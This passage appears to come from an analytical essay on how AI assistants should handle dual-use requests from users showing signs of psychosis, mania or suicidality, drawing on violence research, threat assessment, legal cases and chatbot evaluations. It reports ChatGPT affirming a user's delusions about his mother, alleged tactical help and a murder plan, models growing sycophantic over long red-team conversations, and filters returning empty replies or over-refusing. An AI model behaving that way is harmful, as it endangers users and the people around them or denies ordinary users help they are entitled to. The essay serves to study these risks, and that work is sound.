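A mental-state cue can change the decision only when the request is ordinary and the user hasn't given a harmful purpose. Questions about shotgun licences, pool chemicals and people's addresses are often like this. Even then, the alarming part may be what the user believes and wants, rather than the illness. Suppose a user writes that the man next door is pumping gas through the wall, and then asks how to get a shotgun. The user believes a particular person is attacking them and wants a weapon. Someone with no illness, in a bitter feud over a fence, would be just as worrying if they wrote about their neighbour with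 the same conviction.

The right response is less clear when the user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts asks about a shotgun licence. Nothing suggests a particular victim, so the case for treating this user differently depends on how strongly psychosis in general predicts violence and, separately, on the risk of suicide.

### How strongly mental illness predicts violence

The best-known American evidence comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed people aged 18 to 40 for a year after they left psychiatric hospitals in the 1990s. *Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities* (Steadman, Mulvey and colleagues, 1998) compared patients in one city with 519 people from the same neighbourhoods. Among people without symptoms of substance abuse, it found no significant difference in violence between patients and neighbours. Substance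 abuse raised the rate of violence in both groups and was more common among the patients.

Violence still wasn't rare. In an exchange between the study's critics and its researchers, Torrey, Stanley and colleagues report that 27.5% of the 951 patients committed at least one violent act during the follow-up. About half of the incidents involved hitting, kicking or similar attacks, and only 14% were against strangers. The critics say the neighbours were a poor comparison group, because many lived in some of Pittsburgh's most violent streets. They also say that almost 44% of the people with schizophrenia refused to take part, and suspect that those who refused were more paranoid and more violent than those who agreed. The researchers answer that comparing poor patients with rich neighbours would mostly measure poverty, and that nobody knows which way the refusals biased the result. They add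 that only 7.4% of the patients were delusional at the time of a violent incident.

The comparison suggests only that if you already know where someone lives and whether they misuse drink or drugs, learning that they recently left a psychiatric hospital doesn't help much in judging their risk of violence. Larger studies suggest that psychosis and violence are related, and the comparison doesn't show otherwise.

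*Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) combined 20 studies of 18,423 people with schizophrenia or other psychoses. Of these, 9.9% had been violent, compared with 1.6% of the general population. The odds of violence were 4.0 times as high for men with psychosis as for men in the general population, but 2.0 times as high when the researchers used a more conservative method and adjusted for social background in the four studies that allowed it. Compared with the general population, the odds were 8.9 times as high for people with psychosis who also misused substances and 2.1 times as high for those who didn't. People who misused substances but had no psychosis were about as likely to be violent as people who had both problems.

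The association with homicide is much stronger. Fazel and colleagues found that 0.3% of people with schizophrenia had killed someone, compared with 0.02% of the general population. A rule that treated everyone with schizophrenia as a possible killer would still be wrong about 997 of every 1,000 people.

By 2022, pooled studies of more than 51,000 people with schizophrenia and related conditions still showed an association with violence. Official records over 35 years showed violence by fewer than one in four of the men and fewer than one in twenty of the women. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies, quoted in The Hospitalist, warned against concluding that these disorders by themselves cause violence. Comparisons between siblings address part of his concern, because siblings share parents and much of their upbringing. In *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence*, a large Swedish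 study, people with psychiatric disorders were three to four times as likely as their unaffected siblings to commit violence, with a similar increase in their risk of suffering it.

People with psychosis are therefore more violent on average than other people, and campaigners who deny this are wrong. But a diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 4, is a much weaker cue than the one in the rope example, which had an invented ratio of 50 and was still usually wrong.

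People with psychosis also commit only a small part of all violence. Fazel and colleagues attributed between 3.2% and 9.9% of violent crime to psychosis in the six studies that allowed the calculation. *The economic impact of violence perpetration in severe mental illness* (Senior, Fazel and Tsiachristas, 2020) estimated that people with schizophrenia-type or bipolar disorders, about 1.1% of the population, committed 5.3% of violent incidents in England and Wales in 2015–16. If they had been violent only as often as everyone else, total violence would have been about 4% lower. Even an assistant that identified every one of them and refused them all dangerous help could not prevent the other 95% or so of violent incidents.

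The severity of someone's symptoms doesn't help much in predicting violence either. *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis* (Lagerberg, Lambe and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that followed people with psychotic or bipolar disorders over time. The odds ratios for violence were 5.8 for having recently been a victim of violence, 3.5 for a criminal history and 2.4 for substance misuse. The overall score for symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations showed no clear link with violence, although the estimate was very imprecise. Paranoia seemed more important, but only two groups of patients provided data on it. An assistant that becomes more suspicious as a user's beliefs become stranger is therefore relying on a poor predictor of violence.

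Many of the people an assistant would suspect because of their mental state are themselves in danger. In the MacArthur study, 43% of discharged psychiatric patients said that someone had been violent towards them within a year, and 28% said they had been violent to others (Psychiatric News, 2017).

### What threat assessors look for

Police and psychiatrists who assess threats start from what a person has done. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which opened in 2006, brings the two professions together to deal with people who pursue politicians or the royal family.

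Most of the people the Centre deals with are mentally ill. Researchers found evidence of serious mental illness in 84% of people who had approached or written to the royal family in worrying ways. Yet James, Farnham and Wilson (2014), in *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, argue that illness can't be used to pick out future assassins, because psychotic illness affects nearly 1% of people and assassins are extraordinarily rare. The Centre considers illness only after someone has sent a disturbing letter or turned up at a palace, when knowing about it helps staff understand the person's motives and decide what to do. Of 100 cases the Centre handled, 57 led to a hospital admission.

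Farnham (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked at the Centre since it opened, described its criteria in evidence to the public inquiry into the 2023 Nottingham attacks. Staff look for a combination of mental disorder, fixation and a threat, and mental illness alone isn't a reason to take on a case.

In a 2012 paper, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and three colleagues, including James, set out a broader list of "warning behaviours". These include fixation, direct threats, leakage (telling someone else about an intention to do harm), and researching or preparing for an attack. None of these is a diagnosis. Fixation is often harmless, but according to *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, assessors worry when it turns hostile and absolute and the person's work and relationships start to deteriorate.

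It often comes with a grievance, a lasting sense of having suffered a wrong that someone must answer for. James, Farnham and colleagues stress the importance of grievance in *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (2022).

An assistant could notice some of these behaviours better than most people. Users confide in it, which is a form of leakage, and they use it for research, which may be preparation. It knows much less about what they do offline, such as whether they have followed someone home.

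The method has serious limits. Researchers identified many of the warning behaviours by looking back at people who had attacked, so we can't tell from that work how many others behaved the same way and never hurt anyone. Attacks on public figures are so rare that studies often measure attempts to approach the person instead. Those studies have found mixed results on whether threats predict an approach. The Centre's 100 cases had no comparison group, so some of those people might have reached hospital without the Centre's involvement.

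The Centre also missed Valdo Calocane, who killed three people in Nottingham in 2023. Two years earlier, he had travelled a long way and asked officers to arrest him. Farnham says the request seemed odd, but Calocane showed no obvious symptoms and didn't appear fixated, so the Centre recorded the referral and did nothing more. It received about 1,500 referrals that year and rejected about a third. Farnham thinks nobody can accurately predict whether an individual will commit serious violence, because any attempt produces too many false positives. A chatbot would have only what the user typed, which is less than the police records and officers' accounts of meeting Calocane that Farnham's team had.

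### What gun laws show about status and behaviour

The United States has tried restricting guns by psychiatric history and by recent behaviour. Since 1968, federal law has barred people from owning guns if an authority has committed them to a psychiatric hospital against their will, or has formally found them dangerous or incompetent because of mental illness. A diagnosis or a voluntary stay doesn't trigger the ban. The ban can last for decades after the person has recovered.

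The sociologist Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied the ban's effect on about 23,000 people with serious mental illness in Connecticut. After the state began sharing its commitment records with the national background-check system in 2007, violent crime fell by about half among the people the ban covered. That is a success for a law based on history, but the ban covered only about 7% of the group, so it made very little difference to the group's total violent crime.

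More than twenty states also have red flag laws, which allow extreme risk protection orders. The police, and in many states relatives, can ask a judge to remove someone's guns because of recent threats or dangerous acts. The person gets a hearing, usually within weeks, and the order typically expires after a year unless the judge renews it. A diagnosis such as schizophrenia is neither necessary nor sufficient for an order.

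Swanson and colleagues estimated that Connecticut prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 times that police removed someone's guns. The evidence about harm to others is much weaker. Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which people had threatened or seemed to be planning mass shootings. None of the shootings took place after judges issued their orders, but nobody knows how many would have happened without the orders. Researchers haven't shown that such orders have a clear effect on gun assaults or homicides.

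So the case for orders based on behaviour is that they reach dangerous people who have no psychiatric history, spare harmless people who have one, end unless someone renews them, and give the person a chance to answer. It doesn't depend on proof that they prevent more murders. An assistant that withholds help can copy most of this by relying on recent conduct towards a particular target and letting old suspicions lapse. No judge reviews its decisions, which is a good reason to keep its restrictions narrow.

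### Two cases in which there were warning signs

In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, and his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, dead in the house they shared. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had posted videos online of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which it agreed with his belief that people were conspiring against him and treated his mother's annoyance over a printer as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance device.

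Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's delusions and turned them on his mother. The videos support the claim that it affirmed the delusions, but they don't show what he would have done without it, and he had had problems with alcohol and the police for years. The public chats contain no discussion of killing her, so a rule against giving dangerous information to delusional users would have had nothing obvious to block in them. The relevant rule is against affirming delusions, and it matters most when the delusion is about someone the user can easily reach.

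According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems for detecting misuse flagged it, but the company didn't tell the police.

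O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to the Canadian government. Staff reviewed the account and saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered the suspect's second account and gave it to the police. The ban had ended the conversations on the first account, which were the company's best source of information about a person it had already judged worrying.

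Much else is in dispute. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from a law firm with an interest in such cases, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. British Columbia's own suit similarly alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors allege OpenAI knew an attack was coming, which goes well beyond what the company has admitted. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, reports a further claim that the shooter got tactical advice from ChatGPT. If so, the fault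 lay in answering questions whose content was dangerous. Outsiders can't check, because the chats aren't public. The province's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to share them with her government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring conversations to the police. In August 2025 it said it might contact them if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it didn't refer cases of self-harm. By the time of O'Leary's letter, reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time before treating violence as a possible imminent risk, and experts in mental health and behaviour were helping with difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police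 and better detection of banned users who return.

With the looser criteria, OpenAI should miss fewer attackers but will report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Its letter doesn't say how many people it refers or what happens to them, and without that information nobody can judge whether the tradeoff is a good one.

By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits for consumer harm and wrongful death, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A more recent suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him. If that is true, ChatGPT should have refused to write such a plan for anyone, whatever their mental state.

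### Whether AI companies should have a duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the therapist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

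Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. This might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. California later limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states permit therapists to warn but don't require it.

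The argument for extending the duty to AI companies is strongest when an employee has read the messages. By then the company knows something the potential victim doesn't, and a phone call takes very little effort. OpenAI already makes such calls voluntarily, so a legal duty would mainly stop it from setting the threshold wherever it likes.

The court, however, based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient. A therapist has training, has met the patient, and can respond by arranging more appointments or a hospital bed, whereas a company knows the user only as a customer and has only a transcript to go on. OpenAI relies on similar doubts to deny any duty to warn in the Florida State University case. If a company with a billion users reported one in 100,000 of them each year, the police would receive 10,000 reports a year, most of them probably about people who would never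 have attacked anyone. A police visit to someone who is paranoid can itself end in injury or death.

A duty to warn may also discourage dangerous people from speaking openly. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting means less violence.

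A narrow duty to report looks defensible if it applies only when a human reviewer has seen a serious threat against an identifiable person or place, such as a school. It would protect companies that make an honest mistake, whether by reporting or by failing to report, and require them to publish how many people they report. It shouldn't depend on a diagnosis, because neither the Tarasoff ruling nor the evidence on violence gives a reason to report a threat from a person with schizophrenia more readily than the same threat from anyone else. Whether such a duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account depends on messages the public hasn't seen.

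### The same address, asked for in different circumstances

Suppose a user named Martin asks an assistant for the new address of Claire, his former partner, who moved out in the spring.

In one conversation, Martin mentions that he has schizophrenia and asks for help finding Claire's address so he can send her some books she left behind. He sounds friendly and shows no sign of a delusion. The assistant should do whatever it would do for a man who hadn't mentioned an illness. That might well mean declining, since Claire may have chosen not to tell him where she lives, and suggesting that he message her or give the books to a mutual friend. A company can have a general rule against locating private individuals, and the rule is fairer if the assistant applies it to everyone.

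Suppose that Martin says nothing about a diagnosis, but writes that Claire is putting thoughts into his head through his phone and that he has to find her to make it stop. The assistant should withhold the address because he believes Claire is hurting him and wants to reach her, not because he may well be psychotic. It should tell him plainly that it won't help find her, avoid agreeing that she is doing this, and ask whether he feels safe and what he means to do if he finds her. It can also show him how to check his phone for spyware, in case his story is partly true. He hasn't threatened Claire, so this message alone wouldn't justify calling the police, but a reply that he would have to hurt her might.

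In the last version, Martin is polite and articulate, and gives no psychiatric cues. Over two weeks he has asked when the late shift ends at Claire's hospital, whether a person can tell that their location is being shared, and how to trace a car from its number plate. Now he wants her address so that he can return a parcel. Each question could be innocent, but together they look like preparation to stalk or harm her. The assistant should refuse to give him her address or any more help finding her, and a human reviewer should look at the conversation.

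This Martin may be the most dangerous of the three. In 1999, the psychiatrist Paul Mullen and colleagues studied 145 stalkers at an Australian forensic clinic. Those with and without psychosis were equally likely to make threats, but those without it were twice as likely to go on to assault someone. The clinic saw only people referred by courts, doctors or others, so the ratio may not hold for chatbot users. Even so, an assistant that looked for signs of mental illness would question the man with the books and give this Martin the address.

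## Choosing a response when the signs are strong

Refusing to help Martin find Claire makes her safer, even if he closes the app in a rage. But when the user is the person in danger, a reply that drives them away may do more harm than the answer would have. The assistant therefore needs more options than answering and refusing, and a way to choose among them.

### Eight possible responses

The table lists the options roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

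| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | Everyone gets what they came for | Nothing, if the user is well | The answer helps someone carry out a plan |
| Answer and ask directly about safety | Gives a person in crisis an opening to talk | A moment's awkwardness for everyone else | The person takes the answer and ignores the question |
| Answer without the risky detail | Does most of what the user asked | A gap that some users need to fill | The person finds the detail elsewhere |
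| Delay | Lets a crisis or a manic high pass | Missed deadlines and lost chances | The person uses another app that doesn't wait |
| Refuse, with support | Keeps a dangerous fact out of the conversation | The user loses the help and may feel accused | The person leaves with neither the answer nor the support |
| Reroute to another model | A model with better training for distress takes over | A change of manner that the user didn't choose | The other model is no better, or misses the context |
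| Alert a trusted contact | Involves someone who knows the user | Discloses something private, for good | The user never named a contact, or named the wrong one |
| Call emergency services | Gets help to someone already in danger | A police visit, and perhaps a forced hospital stay | Nobody knows where the user is, or the visit turns violent |

The order isn't strict. Rerouting that the user barely notices intrudes less than a refusal, though it could change every later reply.

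Leaving out a detail works best when the user doesn't need it. A novelist can get a moving scene about a character's suicide without an accurate account of the method. Leaving out a detail doesn't help with the request for rope, because the location of the shop is the whole answer. Delay suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as Ruth's transfer of her savings. But if the assistant can't contact her the next day, she has to come back and ask again.

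Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed companies' practice in early 2026 and knew of none that called the police or connected a user directly to a human helper over self-harm. That restraint seems right as a default, because people who fear a forced hospital stay will stop confiding. It is much harder to defend when a user writes that they have already hurt themselves and gives an address.

### When a response is worth its cost

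Let p be the probability that the user is at risk, B the harm that a response averts if they are, and C its cost to them if they aren't. (In Learned Hand's formula, B was the burden of a precaution. Here it is the benefit.) Compared with answering as usual, the response averts B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worth making when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

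p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, using invented values, that refusing prevents 100 units of harm if the user is at risk and causes 2 units if not. Answering and asking directly about safety prevents only 30 units but causes only 0.1. If p is the probability that the user is at risk, refusing is better than answering as usual when p is above 2/102, or about 2%. Answering with the question is better than answering as usual when p is above 0.1/30.1, or about 0.3%.

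The person asking about rope had an estimated 2.4% chance of being at risk, so either response is better than doing nothing. To choose between them, the assistant has to compare what each gains overall:

- refusing: 0.024 × 100 − 0.976 × 2 = 0.45
- answering with a safety question: 0.024 × 30 − 0.976 × 0.1 = 0.62

Asking the question is better than refusing when p is below about 2.6%. Refusing averts 70 more units of harm but causes 1.9 more, so it becomes the better choice once 70p exceeds 1.9(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1.9/71.9.

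Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell 2.4% from 2.6%. The values are just as uncertain, and modest changes to them change the crossover a lot.

| Change to the invented values | Refusing beats the question when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| The question averts 20, not 30 | 2.3% |
| A needless refusal costs 1, not 2 | 1.3% |
| A needless refusal costs 5, not 2 | 6.5% |
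| Refusing averts 50, not 100 | 8.7% |
| Refusing averts 30 or less | Never |

Someone who wants to refuse the rope request can therefore get that result by lowering the question's benefit from 30 to 20, and someone who wants to answer it can keep the original values. Using the formula makes them say which number they disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right.

The most important of these numbers is the benefit of refusing, which is the chance that a refusal prevents a death multiplied by how bad the death is. If a death counts as 10,000 units, a benefit of 100 means that refusing 100 people at risk would save one of them. If they can all find a hardware shop in ten seconds without the assistant, refusing may save closer to one in 10,000. The benefit then falls to 1, and refusing is better than answering as usual only when p exceeds 67%.

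These units treat one death as equal to 5,000 needless refusals, and many people would say a death is far worse. Giving a death more weight raises the value of every response that prevents any deaths, including the question. It also makes the drawbacks of each response matter less by comparison, so the choice depends more on which response saves more people.

The assistant can also ask why the user wants something before it answers. In the earlier example, nine in ten ordinary users gave an innocent explanation for wanting rope, and three in ten people at risk invented one. An innocent explanation lowers p to 0.8%, and any other reply raises it to about 15%. On the original values, refusing does more harm than good in the first case and is clearly worthwhile in the second. If the assistant refuses only users who give no innocent explanation, it averts 100 units of harm for seven in ten of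 the people at risk. Ordinary users each lose 0.1 units by being asked, and one in ten of them loses another 2 by being refused needlessly. The overall gain is 0.024 × 70 − 0.976 × 0.3, or about 1.4, more than twice what either of the other responses achieves.

More people will lie once they learn that the assistant's answer depends on what they say, but asking first remains the best response in this example until about six in ten of those at risk lie. OpenAI bans asking users about their intent before deciding whether to refuse. If that ban covers self-harm, it rules out asking first.

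The same method gives a different result for the trip to Iceland. The traveller had about a 26% chance of being psychotic or manic, but a foolish trip is a much smaller harm than a death. Suppose refusing to list flights averts 5 units of harm if the traveller is ill and causes 2 if they are well. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of illness is above 29%. If mentioning the lack of sleep and then listing the flights averts 3 units and causes 0.1, it is worthwhile above about 3%. So the assistant should mention the lack of sleep and find the flights, though a slightly worse trip or a slightly stronger cue would make refusing worth considering.

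### Whether withholding prevents deaths

Nobody seems to have measured whether an assistant's refusal prevents suicides. The closest evidence is on means restriction, which means making a lethal method harder to reach in order to prevent suicide.

In September 1998, the British government limited the amount of paracetamol, a common painkiller, that shops and pharmacies could sell in one packet. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) report in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales averaged 212 a year in the six years before the change and 154 in the six years after, a fall of 27%. But *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, by the researchers who produced those figures, compared the fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence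 that the limits had caused it.

The effect of limiting paracetamol pack sizes is still disputed. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* describes apparent benefits in England and Wales, including fewer liver transplants, but none in Scotland. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a later Scottish study, credits the limits with reducing deaths and transplants across the United Kingdom. It also notes that Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning, some of it accidental. The limits probably saved lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

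The evidence on barriers at bridges and similar places is much stronger. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies of places where many people had died. Where the authorities restricted access and took no other measures, deaths at the site fell by 91%.

Critics of barriers worry that people will go elsewhere or choose another method. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* describes an earlier review by Jane Pirkis and colleagues that seemed to support this concern in part. The review found 86% fewer deaths at sites with barriers but 44% more at similar sites nearby, for a net fall of 28%. The nearby increase was based on small numbers. One of the larger studies had reported a 63% rise at neighbouring bridges. With more years of data, its researchers found a 20% fall,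 and they attributed the early rise to news coverage of bridge suicides.

Too and colleagues found no change in deaths at nearby sites of the same type. Deaths at other kinds of site rose by 19%, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Suicides by the same method fell by 23% overall. Total suicides, which six of the studies recorded, fell by 3%, with a plausible range from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. An Australian study found that such sites account for only about 1% of all suicides, so even a barrier that saved nearly everyone would be hard to detect in the total. The figures can't rule out that barriers move some deaths elsewhere, but they give little reason to expect many to move.

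These results apply only partly to an assistant. Someone who finds a fence on a bridge has to travel to another one, and may have been thinking about that bridge in particular, whereas a user whom an assistant refuses can immediately try a search engine. The comparison is closer when the information is hard to find, or when the assistant would do something a search engine can't, such as fitting advice to the user's circumstances and answering follow-up questions. In those cases a refusal may delay someone long enough to matter.

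Safety barriers and limits on paracetamol sales apply to everyone, whatever their state of mind. The evidence for means restriction therefore mostly supports withholding dangerous details from all users, and gives much less support to withholding ordinary facts from users who seem unwell.

### Asking directly, and giving a number

*Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* concludes that discussing suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. In one small study it describes, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide had not distressed them. Many people fear the opposite, that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. In a 2015 survey cited in the review, 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

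Healthy people also seem to tolerate being asked about suicide, which matters because most people an assistant asks won't be at risk. *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* describes studies that screened whole classrooms of teenagers. The questions didn't increase suicidal thoughts, and students at high risk reported less distress. According to *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, suicidal people in such research are considerably more likely to report relief than distress at being asked.

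In nearly all of this work, however, people had agreed to answer a researcher's or clinician's questions and could get help afterwards, whereas a user who wants to tie down a mattress has not agreed to be questioned. The evidence supports the example's assumption that asking the question does little harm (0.1), but it gives little basis for estimating how much harm a chatbot prevents by asking it.

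The evidence on referring people to crisis lines is weaker still. Authorities often put up signs and telephones at places where many people have died by suicide, to encourage people to seek help. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) reviewed this approach and three others. In 2025, Too and colleagues found only one eligible study of such encouragement by itself, which was not enough to estimate an average effect. Search engines have shown crisis numbers for over a decade, but there is little published evidence on how often people call a number after a machine gives it to them.

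The way a helper makes the referral probably matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one helper introduces the person directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. They also distinguish a phone number from a safety plan, which the person and a helper write together and which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. An assistant can help write one, or let the user rehearse what they would say to a crisis line. The assistant should still give a phone number, since including it takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't assume that doing so has dealt with the crisis.

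### How chatbots do in tests

Chatbots generally refuse when the question itself is dangerous. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote 30 questions related to suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how risky a direct answer would be. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk category. McBain called this "quite reassuring" in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

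PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that answers to questions of intermediate risk varied from one chatbot to another and didn't follow the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT also kept giving an outdated hotline number. The questions came without any surrounding conversation, so the study tested how the chatbots judged content. But most dual-use requests are of intermediate risk, where the chatbots were least consistent.

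A model can also respond badly without revealing anything dangerous. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play five invented clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, and the therapists rated 829 replies. The model expressed empathy in nearly all of them but invited the person to say more in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the disclosures added up, and by the seventh message they were about 16% as likely as at the start.

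The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk and less likely to keep the person talking, which is roughly the opposite of what a therapist would do. Only one model, from early 2025, was tested. The therapists judged its replies against clinical guidelines and couldn't measure how a real person in crisis would have reacted.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots seemed to have contributed to serious harm. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios in which a user's condition gradually worsens. Four models replied to the scenarios, and GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 53% of the replies as helpful and 37% as harmful. GPT-5 had the highest share of helpful replies, at 87%, while a model popular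 for role-play had 26%.

GPT-5 did worst at the earliest stage of distress, where the judge rated 76% of its replies helpful, compared with 93% at the fourth stage. This is consistent with ambiguous signs being harder to recognise. But GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages, and the judge was a smaller model from the same family, which may have raised GPT-5's scores. The simulated users also followed a script, so they kept getting worse however well a model answered.

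*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond once they have recognised a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and set criteria for what a good reply to each should contain. Of 25 recent models, the best met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%, although they could see the criteria while writing them.

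The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. But when the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, they found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and that the advice was mostly just incomplete or too general.

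Rein and colleagues also found an example of how a blunt safety filter fails. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as successes would have scored every empty reply as a success.

DistressBench is biased towards long replies, which have more chances to meet its criteria. The leading model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, a lot to read in a crisis, and fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. They also found only a weak link between a model's score and clinicians' overall judgement of its replies. A high score means that a reply contains the recommended steps, but the reply may not help the person reading it.

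The test closest to withholding comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

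The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few still helped with farewell notes. Writing a farewell note for someone who means to die is hard to defend. Helping with a short story is harder to judge, since people also write about suicidal feelings to survive them, and Transluce calls this a grey area.

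None of these tests randomly assigned real users to get an answer or a refusal and then checked how they were a week later. Such a trial would be ethically difficult when the answer might be dangerous. Companies could more easily compare two forms of support, such as a standard hotline message and a direct question followed by help contacting someone.

### The case against avoidance, and the case for caution

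Kaveladze and colleagues argue that companies should model their chatbots on "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis, talk to the person and connect them with care. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to it. It would keep talking to the user before and during a referral, and look for help the person could realistically use, such as a peer group or advice about housing. It would admit its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. They intend the proposal for adults and older adolescents.

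Their case rests on the harm that avoidance may do. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time and gets a standard hotline message may decide not to mention them again. A person who has had a bad experience with a hotline gets nothing useful from the same message. In a survey they cite, most American adults who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help as possible and worried less about harm. But people who had suffered the worst harm couldn't answer that survey. Two of the authors work for a company that sells suicide-prevention training, the kind of approach they recommend.

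The case for caution is that a longer conversation gives the model more chances to go wrong. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw one model into bad behaviour. The testers recorded violations in 18 of them, most often flattery or going along with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause these failures, the figure doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use. Still, the failures of a supportive conversation are harder to predict than those of a short refusal with a phone number, because the conversation can seem to be going well for an hour before it does damage.

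The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kaveladze and colleagues mainly object to refusing to talk, not to withholding a dangerous detail. They still disagree about how long the conversation should go on, and the answer depends on how reliably the particular model behaves as it continues. A company whose model becomes too agreeable after 40 exchanges has a good reason to guide the person towards human help sooner.

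### Telling the user what changed

In late September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Many were paying subscribers, and they complained that OpenAI had switched models without telling them and was treating them like patients. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that rerouted sensitive messages one at a time.

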